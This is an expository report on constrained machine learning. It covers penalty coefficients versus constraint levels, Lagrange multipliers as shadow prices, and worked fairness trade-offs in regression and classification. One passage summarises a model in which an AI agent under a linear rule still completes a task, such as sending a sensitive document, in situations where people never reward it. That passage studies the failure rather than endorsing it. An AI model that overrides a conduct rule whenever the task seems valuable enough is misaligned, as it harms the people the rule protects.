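# Task Performance and Safety Constraints in Machine Learning: When Meeting a Requirement Costs Performance, and How Much

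## The question and its terms

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. The developer chooses a number to represent good performance, such as the share of correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make that number as good as possible. Most systems that matter to people must also meet requirements that the number doesn't capture. A hiring model should not misjudge one group of applicants more than another, a program that sets insulin doses should not cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a chatbot should help its users without giving harmful advice. Constrained learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such requirements into training.

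The practical question is whether meeting safety requirements makes a system worse at its task, and by how much. It may, but in some cases a developer can improve both safety and task performance at once. The outcome depends on the data, the strictness of the requirement and the training method. These effects are hard to discuss without a few exact terms.

### Objectives, constraints and levels

The *primary objective* is the quantity the learner has to optimise, either error, which it minimises, or reward or helpfulness, which it maximises. A *constraint* is a requirement that some measure of behaviour not exceed a stated number, called the *constraint level*. Lowering the constraint level tightens the requirement.

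Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, worked through a case from each of the main kinds of machine learning. Their case for regression, which means predicting a number, used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The model predicted each student's grade average over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance-exam scores. The primary objective was to minimize the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades. The constraint limited the difference between the mean prediction errors for men and women to 0.05 grade points.

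Classification means predicting a category, in this case whether the same students' grade averages would be above 3.0. The primary objective was accuracy. The researchers imposed several definitions of fairness one at a time, including disparate impact, which comes from American employment law. Under its usual rule of thumb, the acceptance rate of one group must be at least 80% of the other's, so an employer who hires 50% of male applicants must hire at least 40% of female applicants. In the standard form, the constrained quantity is the amount by which the ratio of the two rates falls short of 0.8, and the constraint level is zero.

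In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what comes next. In this case, the policy set the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal, and the researchers tested it on a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The reward was higher the closer blood sugar stayed to its best level through the day. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than it was under the initial policy, the one a physician would have specified.

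A model is *feasible* if it meets every constraint, regardless of how well it performs. A model that breaks a constraint is not a candidate, even if its performance is excellent.

A common method in deep learning softens the constraint by multiplying the constrained quantity by a fixed weight, the *penalty coefficient*, and adding the result to the primary objective. The developer then optimises the sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that a coefficient sets how much of one quantity is traded for the other, but not what level the constrained quantity reaches. They trained a two-class classifier under the requirement that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or below and the six largest gave 75% or more, so none landed on 70%.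 They then used a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the training method raises while the constraint is broken and lowers when it is met with room to spare. This reached the target for 15 of 20 settings of the multiplier's step size. Accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the model that met the requirement using the nearest fixed coefficient. They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a coefficient that works, so the experiment mostly shows how much trial and error a penalty takes.

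Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, where nobody can name a threshold, but object to them for hard requirements. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement as surely as raising a constraint level does, but the relaxation is less visible, and the developer can call it tuning.

The last basic term, the *Pareto frontier*, describes what is achievable. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) defines a solution as lying on the frontier if every other solution that does better on one measure does worse on another. For a single constraint, one can draw the frontier as a curve of the best performance available at each constraint level. Whoever sets the level still has to choose a point on the curve.

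### A worked example

The supplement to the 2019 paper contains an example small enough to solve by hand. An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a score for the quality of their résumés. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B. True aptitude is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, but its mean is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise, which is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) for everyone. The prediction is a linear function of the score (slope times score, plus a constant). The training records include group membership, but a new applicant's résumé does not, so the prediction cannot use it.

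Thomas and colleagues measure unfairness by a gap d, the mean prediction error in group A minus the mean prediction error in group B, where error is predicted minus true aptitude. By this measure, predictions can fairly be higher for a group whose true aptitude is higher. They are unfair only if they run too high, on average, for one group and too low for the other.

Take the line with slope s and constant c. Over both groups together, aptitude has mean 0 and variance 2, the score has variance 3, and their covariance is 2. The mean squared error is then

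3s² − 4s + 2 + c²,

which is smallest at s = 2/3 and c = 0, where it equals 2/3, or 0.667. This is the line that ordinary least squares, the standard method of linear regression, arrives at with unlimited data. Its mean error is s + c − 1 in group A and 1 − s + c in group B, so the gap is

d = 2s − 2,

or −0.67 at the least-squares slope. On a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3 that is a large gap, and it favours group B. In a simulation of 10,000 training sets with 1,000 applicants each, Thomas and colleagues found the same average, −0.67.

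A résumé score is part aptitude and part noise, so the best guess of aptitude discounts the score by a third, which pulls every prediction toward the overall average of zero. The typical member of group A has an aptitude of 1 and gets a prediction of 0.67, while the typical member of group B has an aptitude of −1 and gets −0.67. The discount keeps the squared error low, but it also causes this gap between aptitude and prediction, even though nobody intends to discriminate.

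The supplement rules out other causes of the gap. Unbalanced data cannot be the cause, because the groups are of equal size. Nor can biased records, because training data and future applicants come from the same distribution. More data would not help either, because the slope of 2/3 is already the unlimited-data answer. The supplement is also right that the straight line is not the cause, since the best prediction of any shape still has a gap of 0.65, with an error of 0.662 (own arithmetic). For a score x, that prediction is the slightly bent curve (x + tanh(x/2))/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The supplement gives the line with slope 2/3 instead, which is not quite right, because two normal groups with different means do not add up to one normal population.

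Now impose a constraint: the size of the gap must not exceed a level e, somewhere between 0 and 2/3. What follows, including the table, is own arithmetic from the same set-up. Because d = 2s − 2, the feasible lines are those with slopes from 1 − e/2 to 1 + e/2. The constant c does not affect the gap at all, so the best choice for it is still zero. The error grows as the slope moves away from 2/3, which makes 1 − e/2 the best feasible slope. Putting that into the formula for the error gives the frontier:

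lowest mean squared error = 1 − e + 0.75e².

| Permitted gap e | Best slope | Lowest mean squared error | Rise over least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.768 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.908 | 36% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 50% |

To remove the gap entirely, the employer has to treat every résumé score as accurate, which puts all of the noise into the predictions. The error rises faster as the gap narrows. Cutting the gap from 0.67 to 0.3 adds about 0.10 to the error, and cutting it from 0.3 to zero adds another 0.23.

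This example also illustrates the other terms. A line with slope 1 and constant 10 has no gap, so it is feasible at every level, and its mean squared error is 101. A line with slope 0.5 has an error of 0.75 and a gap of 1. It lies off the frontier because least squares has both a lower error and a smaller gap, so an employer who starts from that line can make the predictions fairer and more accurate at the same time. With a penalty coefficient k on the size of the gap, the best line has a gap of (2/3)(1 − k) for k up to 1, and no gap for any larger k. Reaching a gap of 0.1 therefore takes a coefficient of 0.85. This is also the price of the constraint at that level, meaning the rate at which error rises as the limit on the gap is tightened further. (Thomas and colleagues give about 4.9 for this coefficient, which does not follow from the formula they print.) An employer who guesses 1 instead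 of 0.85 gets an error of 1.000, although a line with an error of 0.908 would have met the 0.1 limit.

A set of requirements can also be impossible to meet. Suppose the employer wants the two groups to have similar mean predictions as well as similar mean prediction errors. The true means differ by 2, so the difference in mean predictions always equals d + 2, and d and d + 2 cannot both be near zero. No model can meet both requirements, so there is no performance loss to measure.

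### Existence, search and evidence

The frontier in the table describes what the best line can do when the distribution of applicants is fully known, so it addresses only whether a better model that meets the requirement exists. Real disputes about how much a requirement reduces performance tend to confuse this question with two others: whether the training method finds such a model, and whether the data can show that it has.

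Whether accuracy and fairness conflict depends on which models and inputs are allowed. With zero gap, the best line has an error of 1.000, while the best curve, still using only the résumé score, has an error of 0.964. If the employer knows each applicant's group and fits a separate line for each group, the gap vanishes and the error falls to 0.5, below that of unconstrained least squares. The figures for the curve and the separate lines are this report's own calculations. In this example, accuracy and fairness conflict only if the employer doesn't know applicants' groups. The employer may well not know them, since résumés do not usually state them, and using this information can itself count as unequal treatment.

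Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, gave the existence question a general form for classification. They defined the frontier as the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach under given fairness limits, with unlimited data and computing power. Any unfairness that remains at the frontier comes from the data distribution, and no choice of algorithm will remove it. An actual model may also fall short of the frontier, and a better method could in principle close that gap. On standard tabular data sets, they found that the best fairness methods of the time had already closed most of it.

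The employer with the slope of 0.5 has not found the better line that exists. The improvement it could make by finding that line doesn't measure how much performance it would have to give up for fairness on the frontier. The same search problem comes up in law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a court may ask whether a firm could have used a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that serves the same business need with smaller disparities between groups. A firm can always retrain its model again in the hope of finding one, so it needs some basis for deciding when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) provides a stopping rule that bounds how much the firm could still gain by continuing to retrain. The guarantee covers a particular retraining process, so a different kind of model or a new input could still do better.

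People most often leave out the question of evidence. In the résumé example, a formula gives the true gap of any line, but an employer can only estimate it from past applicants. If an auditor tests the line with slope 0.95, whose true gap is 0.1, on 500 applicants from each group, the estimate will have a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 0.06 (own arithmetic). That is far too large to distinguish a gap just under 0.1 from one well over it. Thomas and colleagues ran algorithms on this example that return a model only if it passes a safety test, a check on data set aside for the purpose. Good lines existed, but with a permitted gap of 0.1 and a 5% allowance for mistakes, the algorithm with the more approximate test needed around 10,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The one with the stricter test needed around 300,000.

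It matters what the data must show and who must show it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) counts an algorithm as a less discriminatory alternative if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the firm's algorithm, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. The firm's algorithm is on the frontier exactly when no such alternative exists. The proposed test starts from the hypothesis that there is no alternative and looks for evidence against it. With little data, such a test will rarely find that evidence even where a better algorithm exists, so passing the test does not show that the firm's algorithm is on the frontier.

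The data must also be held out, meaning that the model did not train on them. A model that fits its training data closely enough can look accurate and fair on them but be neither for the next applicant. Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found that formal definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm have fundamental problems when no held-out data are available, and concluded that the definitions cannot be purely quantitative and must rely on a standard of reasonableness. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a training constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, and so may a requirement that a developer enforces with a penalty.

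## What mathematics says about the price of a requirement

### The best attainable performance at each level

The frontier in the résumé example is a value function, also called a perturbation function. For any constraint, the value function V(e) is the lowest error that a feasible model can reach when the constraint level is e. In the example, V(e) = 1 − e + 0.75e² for permitted gaps e between 0 and 2/3. If the primary objective is a reward, V(e) is the highest attainable reward, and the inequalities below are reversed.

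Lowering the level can never lower V. Every model with a gap of at most 0.1 also has a gap of at most 0.3, so an employer who permits 0.3 can choose any model that a stricter employer could, and the best model available is at least as good. This holds for any data, type of model or kind of constraint. If a developer adds a constraint and performance goes up, the theorem still holds, because the run without the constraint had missed a better model.

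Tightening a requirement does not always lower performance. A requirement leaves the best achievable performance unchanged exactly when at least one of the best unconstrained models already meets it. This happens when the constraint is slack. In the résumé example, least squares has a gap of 0.67, so a limit of 0.8 changes nothing. It can also happen when several models are equally good. Suppose an employer has 50 places and 100 applicants with the same predicted aptitude, half of them from each group. Any 50 of them have the same expected aptitude, so giving each group half the places does not lower the expected aptitude of those chosen, even if the employer would otherwise have taken 40 people from one group. If all the best models break the requirement, meeting it lowers performance, however good the training method.

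### The slope of the curve

The price of a constraint is the steepness of V at the chosen level. The Lagrange multiplier from the original solution gives this price, so a developer doesn't need to estimate it by solving the whole problem again at a slightly lower level. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends multipliers, which it calls shadow prices, to engineers for this reason. A designer whose robot has a power limit and a safety margin can tell from the two multipliers which constraint is limiting performance.

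The proof is short. The version here follows *The homogenization method for topology optimization of structures* (2019), a work on the design of physical structures. Write f(x) for the error of model x, g(x) for the constrained quantity, and

L = f(x) + λ(g(x) − e).

When the constraint binds, g(x) = e at the best feasible model, so the bracket is zero and L equals V(e). A small change in e shifts the best model, but to first order this has no effect on L, because L is flat in x there. The multiplier λ shifts too, but it multiplies a bracket that is zero. Only the explicit term −λe is left, so V changes at the rate −λ. Lowering the level e by a small amount δ therefore raises the lowest attainable error by about λδ.

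This argument assumes that the best model and the multiplier vary smoothly with the level. A related result holds where V has corners, provided V is convex (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph). *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal multiplier is a subgradient of V, meaning the slope of a line that touches the curve at the chosen level and nowhere rises above it. The multiplier λ therefore bounds the effect of large changes as well as small ones. Tightening the requirement by any amount δ raises V by at least λδ, and loosening it by δ lowers V by at most λδ.

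A problem can have a multiplier for each constraint. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) imposes a requirement at every data point, so each point has its own multiplier. Relaxing the requirement at a point would improve performance a good deal if the multiplier there is large, and would change nothing if it is zero. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) trains a function to predict the multipliers of new samples and proves that the predictions approximately keep this meaning. A developer could use the predictions to find out in which kinds of cases a requirement most reduces performance. However, the result in *Everywhere Learning* concerns the best lower bound on V that weighted versions of the problem can give, and this bound equals V only if there is no duality gap.

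### Why the first steps are cheap

In the résumé example one can compute the multiplier directly and compare it with the slope of V (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this example). A line with slope s has a gap of size 2 − 2s, so

L = 3s² − 4s + 2 + λ(2 − 2s − e).

This is flat in s when 6s − 4 − 2λ = 0, or λ = 3s − 2. The best feasible slope is 1 − e/2, which gives

price = 1 − 1.5e.

Differentiating V gives the same expression with a minus sign, as expected. The price is zero at the least-squares line, where e = 2/3. It is 0.55 at a permitted gap of 0.3, 0.85 at 0.1, and 1 when the employer allows no gap.

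The total rise in error over least squares is 0.75(2/3 − e)². Because of the square, closing half the gap raises the error by only a quarter as much as closing all of it. Closing the first tenth of the gap produces 1% of the full rise, and closing the last tenth produces 19%. This is because the error curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small change to the least-squares slope hardly affects the error, while the gap shrinks in proportion to the change. Further from the minimum the curve is steeper, and the same reduction in the gap adds more error.

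Much of this carries over to other problems. The price starts at zero if the objective is smooth, the unconstrained optimum isn't at the edge of the allowed range, and a small change to the model reduces the constrained quantity at a steady rate. If the objective has a sharp corner at its minimum, the price is positive from the first step. In any convex problem, where the objective and the constrained quantity are both convex functions of the parameters, the price never falls as the level gets tighter. This is because averaging the parameters of the best models at two levels gives a model whose constrained quantity is at most the average of the two levels and whose error is at most the average of the two errors. V is therefore convex too, and gets no less steep as e falls.

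So a developer who has halved a disparity with almost no loss of accuracy shouldn't expect to remove the other half with as little loss. In the résumé example, removing the second half reduces accuracy three times as much as removing the first.

### A fixed weight in place of a level

With a fixed penalty, the developer minimises f(x) + k·g(x) for a chosen coefficient k. Apart from a constant, this is L with the multiplier fixed at k. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in a convex problem the penalty and the constraint can lead to the same model. At the constrained optimum, the slope of f plus λ times the slope of g is zero. If the developer sets k equal to λ, the weighted sum has zero slope at that same model, and a convex function is at its minimum wherever its slope is zero. If other models tie for the lowest sum, the penalty may return one of those instead. Varying k then traces out the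 whole frontier. However, to reach a desired level of the requirement, the developer has to set k to the value of λ at that level, which is usually known only after solving the constrained problem.

If a problem is not convex, there may be no right coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a one-variable problem that they adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most e. The cosine falls and the sine rises as x increases, so the best choice is the largest permitted x, where sin x = e. The lowest attainable value is V(e) = √(1 − e²), and the multiplier is e/√(1 − e²). For a limit of 0.5, the best x is π/6, with a cosine of 0.866 and a multiplier of 0.577.

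If we drop the limit and instead minimise cos x + k sin x, the lowest point is at an end of the range for every k ≥ 0, because between its ends the curve lies above the straight line joining them. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and k at x = π/2.

| What the developer fixes | Resulting x | sin x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient below 1 | π/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient of exactly 1 | 0 or π/2 (a tie) | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
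| Coefficient above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit of 0.5 on sin x | π/6 | 0.5 | 0.866 |

Minimizing the weighted sum with a coefficient below 1 gives a solution that ignores the requirement, while a coefficient above 1 gives one that meets it with the worst value of the objective in the range. Using the correct multiplier, k = 0.577, as the coefficient doesn't help, because the sum is then highest at π/6, the solution the developer wants. It is 1.155 there, compared with 1 at zero and 0.577 at π/2 (own arithmetic).

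The multiplier still correctly measures how fast the objective rises as the limit tightens, since the slope of √(1 − e²) is −e/√(1 − e²). But the first steps now raise the objective most, the reverse of the résumé example. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.9 raises it by 0.436, while tightening from 0.1 to 0 raises it by only 0.005 (own arithmetic). A coefficient large enough to outweigh the early increases is more than large enough to outweigh the later ones, so the minimiser is always at e = 0 or e = 1. On a plot of cosine against sine, the frontier is a quarter circle bulging away from the origin, and a straight line moved towards it from the origin touches it only at the ends.

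Other methods get past the obstacle. Ramirez and colleagues used a multiplier that adjusts during training and recovered the right x at every level they tested, but only after damping the adjustments. A learner that can choose at random between the two endpoints could even do better on average. Choosing each endpoint half the time gives a mean of 0.5 for both sine and cosine.

A one-variable example can't show how often real systems run into this. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, but the shape of V determines whether a coefficient exists, and a non-convex problem can have a bowl-shaped V. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can't check the shape near the desired level without solving the constrained problem there. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on penalties for a hard requirement.

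### Which number should a person have to name?

Even where a suitable coefficient exists, somebody has to choose it, and Thomas and colleagues think a limit is much easier to choose. A limit on the difference in mean prediction errors is in the same units as the errors, so a university administrator can judge whether 0.05 grade points is too much without looking at any data. A sensible coefficient depends on how large the solution's squared error will be, which the administrator would need a separate analysis to find out.

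Ramirez and colleagues make a similar argument from the developer's side. A coefficient has no meaning by itself, because it converts between quantities that may have different units. Its effect is hard to predict, it rarely carries over from one model or task to another, and a developer with several constraints has to choose all the coefficients together.

The résumé example shows that a coefficient chosen for one set of data can work badly on another (own arithmetic). Suppose the employer chose a coefficient of 0.85, which gives a gap of 0.1, and the noise variance of the résumé scores then doubles. The same coefficient now gives a gap of 0.575, and the employer would need a coefficient of 1.8 to bring the gap back to 0.1.

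But fixing the level also has a drawback, because it doesn't limit how much the error increases. With the noisier scores, holding the gap at 0.1 raises the squared error by 81% over least squares, compared with 36% before. An employer who fixes the coefficient instead limits this increase but has to accept whatever gap results. Which choice is better depends on what the requirement is for, and theorems about V can't settle that.

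Ramirez and colleagues also argue that when a requirement is not negotiable, stating it as a required level improves accountability. A model either meets the level or doesn't, so other people can check, report and contest the claim that it does. A penalty coefficient doesn't give them a level to check against. Their example is a language model that must give no unsafe responses. Training with a penalty may produce a model that gives a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, and the formulation contains no record that anyone agreed to this. I find this their most durable argument, since it would hold even if every trade-off curve were convex and tuning took no effort.

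Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case for constrained training. Penalties suit soft preferences, and they are simple to use because the developer keeps a single loss and the usual training software. In many applications, moderate tuning gives an adequate result. Constrained training can be harder to run, since it has to estimate the constraint from small batches of data and may oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement, but this matters only if the requirement is non-negotiable.

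A third option is to fix neither number in advance. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova argues that developers should treat many machine learning problems as having several objectives, and that much of the difficulty of tuning comes from their failure to do so. With this approach, the developer computes a range of solutions along the frontier, and someone then picks one after seeing the trade-offs. This suits an employer who is unsure whether the gap should be 0.1 or 0.3 and wants to know how much performance each would sacrifice. Thomas and colleagues regard the approach as compatible with constraints, since a system can meet a safety requirement first and then balance several other objectives within it. Solving the constrained problem at a series of levels also traces the frontier, including any parts that weighted sums miss.

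### Trading up to a point and then refusing

People often weigh a rule against other goals when little is at stake but refuse to do so when the harm would be serious. Brennan, Lo and Zhao model this pattern in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). In their model, an AI agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example between sending a document and withholding it. Each situation has task stakes t, which rise with the urgency of the request, and conduct stakes c, which rise with the sensitivity of the document. Both run from 0.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25, giving 144 equally likely situations.

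When the conduct stakes c are below 2, people reward completing the task with probability σ(2(t − c)), where t is the task stakes and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For example, they reward it 88% of the time when t is 2 and c is 1. In the 60 situations where c is 2 or more, they never reward it. The model assumes this pattern, and nobody measured it in real people.

The agent completes the task with probability σ(at − bc), where t is the task stakes, c is the conduct stakes, and the weights a and b are the same in every situation. If a is above zero, a valuable enough task pushes this probability towards 1, however high the conduct stakes are. If a is zero, the agent ignores the value of the task and completes it at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done. On a plot of the two stakes, the rule's lines of equal probability are straight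 and parallel, while the pattern to be copied has a fixed boundary at c = 2.

The best-fitting weights, 2.18 and 2.98, are a compromise. At conduct stakes of 2 and task stakes of 3, where people never reward the task, the agent completes it 64% of the time (own arithmetic). At conduct stakes of 2.5, it completes the task more than half the time once the task stakes pass 3.4. Brennan and colleagues score a rule by the growth of a population of agents in which only those that took the rewarded action leave copies. By this measure, the best linear rule falls behind the ideal by about 7% per generation. A rule that tracks how often people have rewarded the task in each situation falls behind by about 0.5% after 20,000 generations.

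The failure comes from using only two linear terms. Adding a large fixed penalty whenever c reaches 2 would let a weighted rule match the assumed pattern arbitrarily closely, if the task stakes have an upper limit (own reasoning). It is less certain that a trained network would use a marker showing that c has reached 2 in this way. Brennan and colleagues trained small networks to predict which action people reward, and tested them at conduct stakes of 2.5 and task stakes of 6, twice the highest value in training. A network without the marker gave the task action a probability of 0.08, while an otherwise identical network with the marker as an extra input gave it 0.43.

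A developer could instead prohibit the task action in situations where people refuse. Brennan and colleagues compared this with learning from experience over 139 encounters with one such situation, checking one decision each time. An agent that started with no leaning either way broke the rule 4.5 times on average. One that started with the equivalent of 10,000 past refusals broke it 0.014 times on average, and a prohibition rules out violations. But the prohibition does badly if the developer has misjudged what people want. If people actually reward the task in 5% of encounters, a population under the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average, because all the agents make the same wrong choice together. The severity of that result depends on the assumption that an agent leaves no copies after an unrewarded choice. In a variant where agents that refuse a rewarded task keep some copies,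 refusing every time can be the best policy even though people occasionally want the task done.

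## Exact prices in classification and regression

For most requirements, nobody can write down the lowest attainable error at each constraint level. One exception is *demographic parity*, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal acceptance rates. If the decision-maker knows each person's group and has accurate probabilities, a short calculation gives the best model that meets the requirement and the accuracy lost by meeting it.

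### Thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose an employer accepts or rejects applicants, and let p be an applicant's probability of success given everything the employer knows, including the applicant's group. Accepting is correct with probability p and rejecting with probability 1 − p, so the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose p is at least 1/2. Reversing one of these decisions lowers its probability of being correct by |2p − 1|, which is 0.02 for an applicant with p = 0.51 and 0.8 for one with p = 0.9. An employer who has to change some decisions therefore loses the least accuracy by starting with the applicants whose p is closest to 1/2.

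Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that when the classifier can use the group, the best one applies a different threshold to each group. To see why, put a multiplier λ on the amount by which group A's acceptance rate exceeds group B's. Accepting one more member of group A adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions, but it also widens the gap. One person moves the rate of a small group more than that of a large one, so the penalty on each acceptance is λ/w, where w is the group's share of all applicants. In group B the same amount is a bonus, because acceptances there narrow the gap. The thresholds are then

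1/2 + λ/(2w) in group A and 1/2 − λ/(2w) in group B,

each with its own group's w. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give them in this form, and *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift. If the unconstrained rule already keeps the gap within the permitted level, λ is zero and nothing changes. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves this also for employers who consider a wrong acceptance worse than a wrong rejection, or the reverse.

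In an example with two groups of equal size, p ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B (own arithmetic throughout the example). With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the employer accepts 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, and 73.1% of decisions are correct. Because the groups are equally large, the two thresholds must move by the same amount t in opposite directions. The acceptance rates become 0.5 − t in group A and (0.3 + t)/0.8 in group B, and both equal 44.4% when t = 0.056. This reverses the decisions for a share t of group A and 1.25t of group B, and each reversal lowers that decision's chance of being correct by t on average. Overall accuracy therefore falls by 1.125t², or 0.35 percentage points.

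An employer could equalise the rates in other ways.

| Method | Acceptance rate in both groups | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Move both thresholds by 0.056 | 44.4% | 0.35 |
| Lower only group B's threshold, to 0.4 | 50% | 0.63 |
| Accept a random fifth of the applicants rejected from group B | 50% | 3.13 |

All three methods meet the requirement exactly, but the random one loses nine times as much accuracy as the best one because it accepts many people who are very unlikely to succeed. If a developer used the random method and reported that fairness reduces accuracy by three points, most of that loss would come from the choice of method.

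With equal groups, w is 1/2 and the thresholds shift by λ. This shift therefore equals the rate at which accuracy falls as the constraint tightens. It starts at zero and reaches 0.056 at full parity. The looser 80% rule for disparate impact only requires the ratio of the two acceptance rates to rise from 75% to 80%, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Group sizes matter too. If group A makes up 90% of the applicants, its threshold rises only to 0.51, while group B's falls to 0.41. Overall accuracy drops by 0.11 points, but accuracy within group B drops by 1.05 points. Group B's drop has little effect on overall accuracy because few applicants are in that group. Whether the extra acceptances are good for group B depends on what happens to people who are accepted and then fail, which accuracy doesn't measure.

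The loss is small in this example because many applicants are borderline. Menon and Williamson illustrate the opposite case, in which the features predict outcomes perfectly. The frontier is then a straight line wherever there is a trade-off, because every reversed decision is certain to be a mistake. Suppose the employer in the example could predict perfectly which of the same applicants would succeed. Success rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B, so closing the ten-point gap would lower accuracy from 100% to 95%, about 14 times the loss with the uncertain predictions (own arithmetic). So if success rates actually differ between groups, better prediction can increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity, although the employer still makes far more correct decisions than before.

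Menon and Williamson also solved the problem for a classifier that cannot use group membership. The threshold for each applicant then rises with the probability, estimated from the other features, that the applicant belongs to the group with the higher acceptance rate. The requirement has less effect if those features reveal little about group membership. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold result to several sensitive features, such as sex and race, and shows that a developer can reach the same classifier by giving each training example its own penalties for the two kinds of error.

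### Predicting a number

In regression, demographic parity is a stronger demand because the whole distribution of predictions, not only the average, has to be the same in each group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently found the exact increase in squared error that this requirement causes.

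Their result uses the squared *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far apart two distributions are. When each group's predictions are ordered from lowest to highest, it is the average squared difference between the two groups' predictions at the same rank, median with median and so on. The *barycentre* of several distributions is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to them, weighted by group size. When each prediction is a single number, the barycentre's value at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank.

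Under parity, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein distances from the groups' distributions of best predictions to their barycentre. Any predictor's mean squared error equals that of the best predictor plus the mean squared difference between their predictions, so the increase is smallest when the best predictions change least. Parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. The smallest change that gives a group this distribution keeps its members in the same order, and the added error is the group's squared Wasserstein distance to the common distribution. The barycentre is the common distribution that minimises the weighted average of these squared distances.

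For two groups with shares w and 1 − w, the increase is w(1 − w) times the squared distance between their prediction distributions (own arithmetic, here and in the next two paragraphs). If the groups are equally large and their predictions have the same shape but means 1 apart, every prediction moves by 0.5 and the squared error rises by 0.25. If one group instead makes up 10% of the population, the error rises by 0.09. The error can rise even when the means are equal. For two equally large groups whose predictions are normal with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, it rises by 0.0625.

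The added error is also simple to calculate for the résumé example from the first section. An employer who knows each applicant's group can fit a separate line for each group, with an error of 0.5. The two groups' predictions have means of 1 and −1 and distributions of the same shape, so demographic parity adds 1 to the error, bringing it to 1.5. Predicting zero for everybody would give an error of 2, so the predictor that satisfies parity still uses some of the information in the résumés. But it underestimates group A by 1 on average and overestimates group B by 1, a gap of 2 in mean prediction error that the separate lines did not have. An employer therefore needs to decide which kind of fairness the requirement is meant to achieve before asking how much error it adds.

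A partial correction adds less error than a full one, for the reason given in the previous section. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a relaxed rule that moves each group's distribution a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the barycentre. This leaves α times the original unfairness, measured in squared distance, and adds (1 − √α)² times the error that a full correction would add. With α = 1/4, the distance between the groups halves, and the error rises by a quarter as much as it would under a full correction.

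Chzhen and colleagues use salaries to illustrate how the fair predictor affects individuals. Candidates who hold the same rank within their respective groups receive the same salary, which is the average of their market salaries weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose the median candidate of a minority group, 20% of the population, earns 40,000 on the market and the median candidate of the majority earns 50,000. Both would get 48,000, so this pair costs the employer 96,000 instead of 90,000 (own arithmetic). The correction depends on ranks, so the employer can estimate it using additional candidates whose market salaries were not recorded.

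The exact formula requires that the predictor can use group membership and that the best predictions have a smooth distribution, without many people tied at one value. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that the prediction that minimizes squared error for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability, while a classifier has to output 0 or 1. The distance to the barycentre therefore isn't the loss in classification accuracy, though it still applies to the scores a classifier computes before applying a threshold.

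### When the records are wrong

These results all measure accuracy against the distribution that produced the data. If the records misrepresent one group, the constraint can improve accuracy on the true outcomes. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a constraint never raises the best attainable performance, because the learner optimises accuracy on the records rather than on the true outcomes the employer cares about.

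*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studied *equal opportunity*, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups among those who would succeed. An example shows how this requirement can help (own arithmetic). Two groups each have 600 applicants. In each group, the best classifier accepts 300 people, of whom 200 would succeed, and rejects 300, of whom 100 would succeed. If the records omit two thirds of the successful members of group B, they contain about 67 successes and 100 failures among the people in B whom the best classifier accepts. An unconstrained learner therefore rejects these people, along with everyone else in group B.

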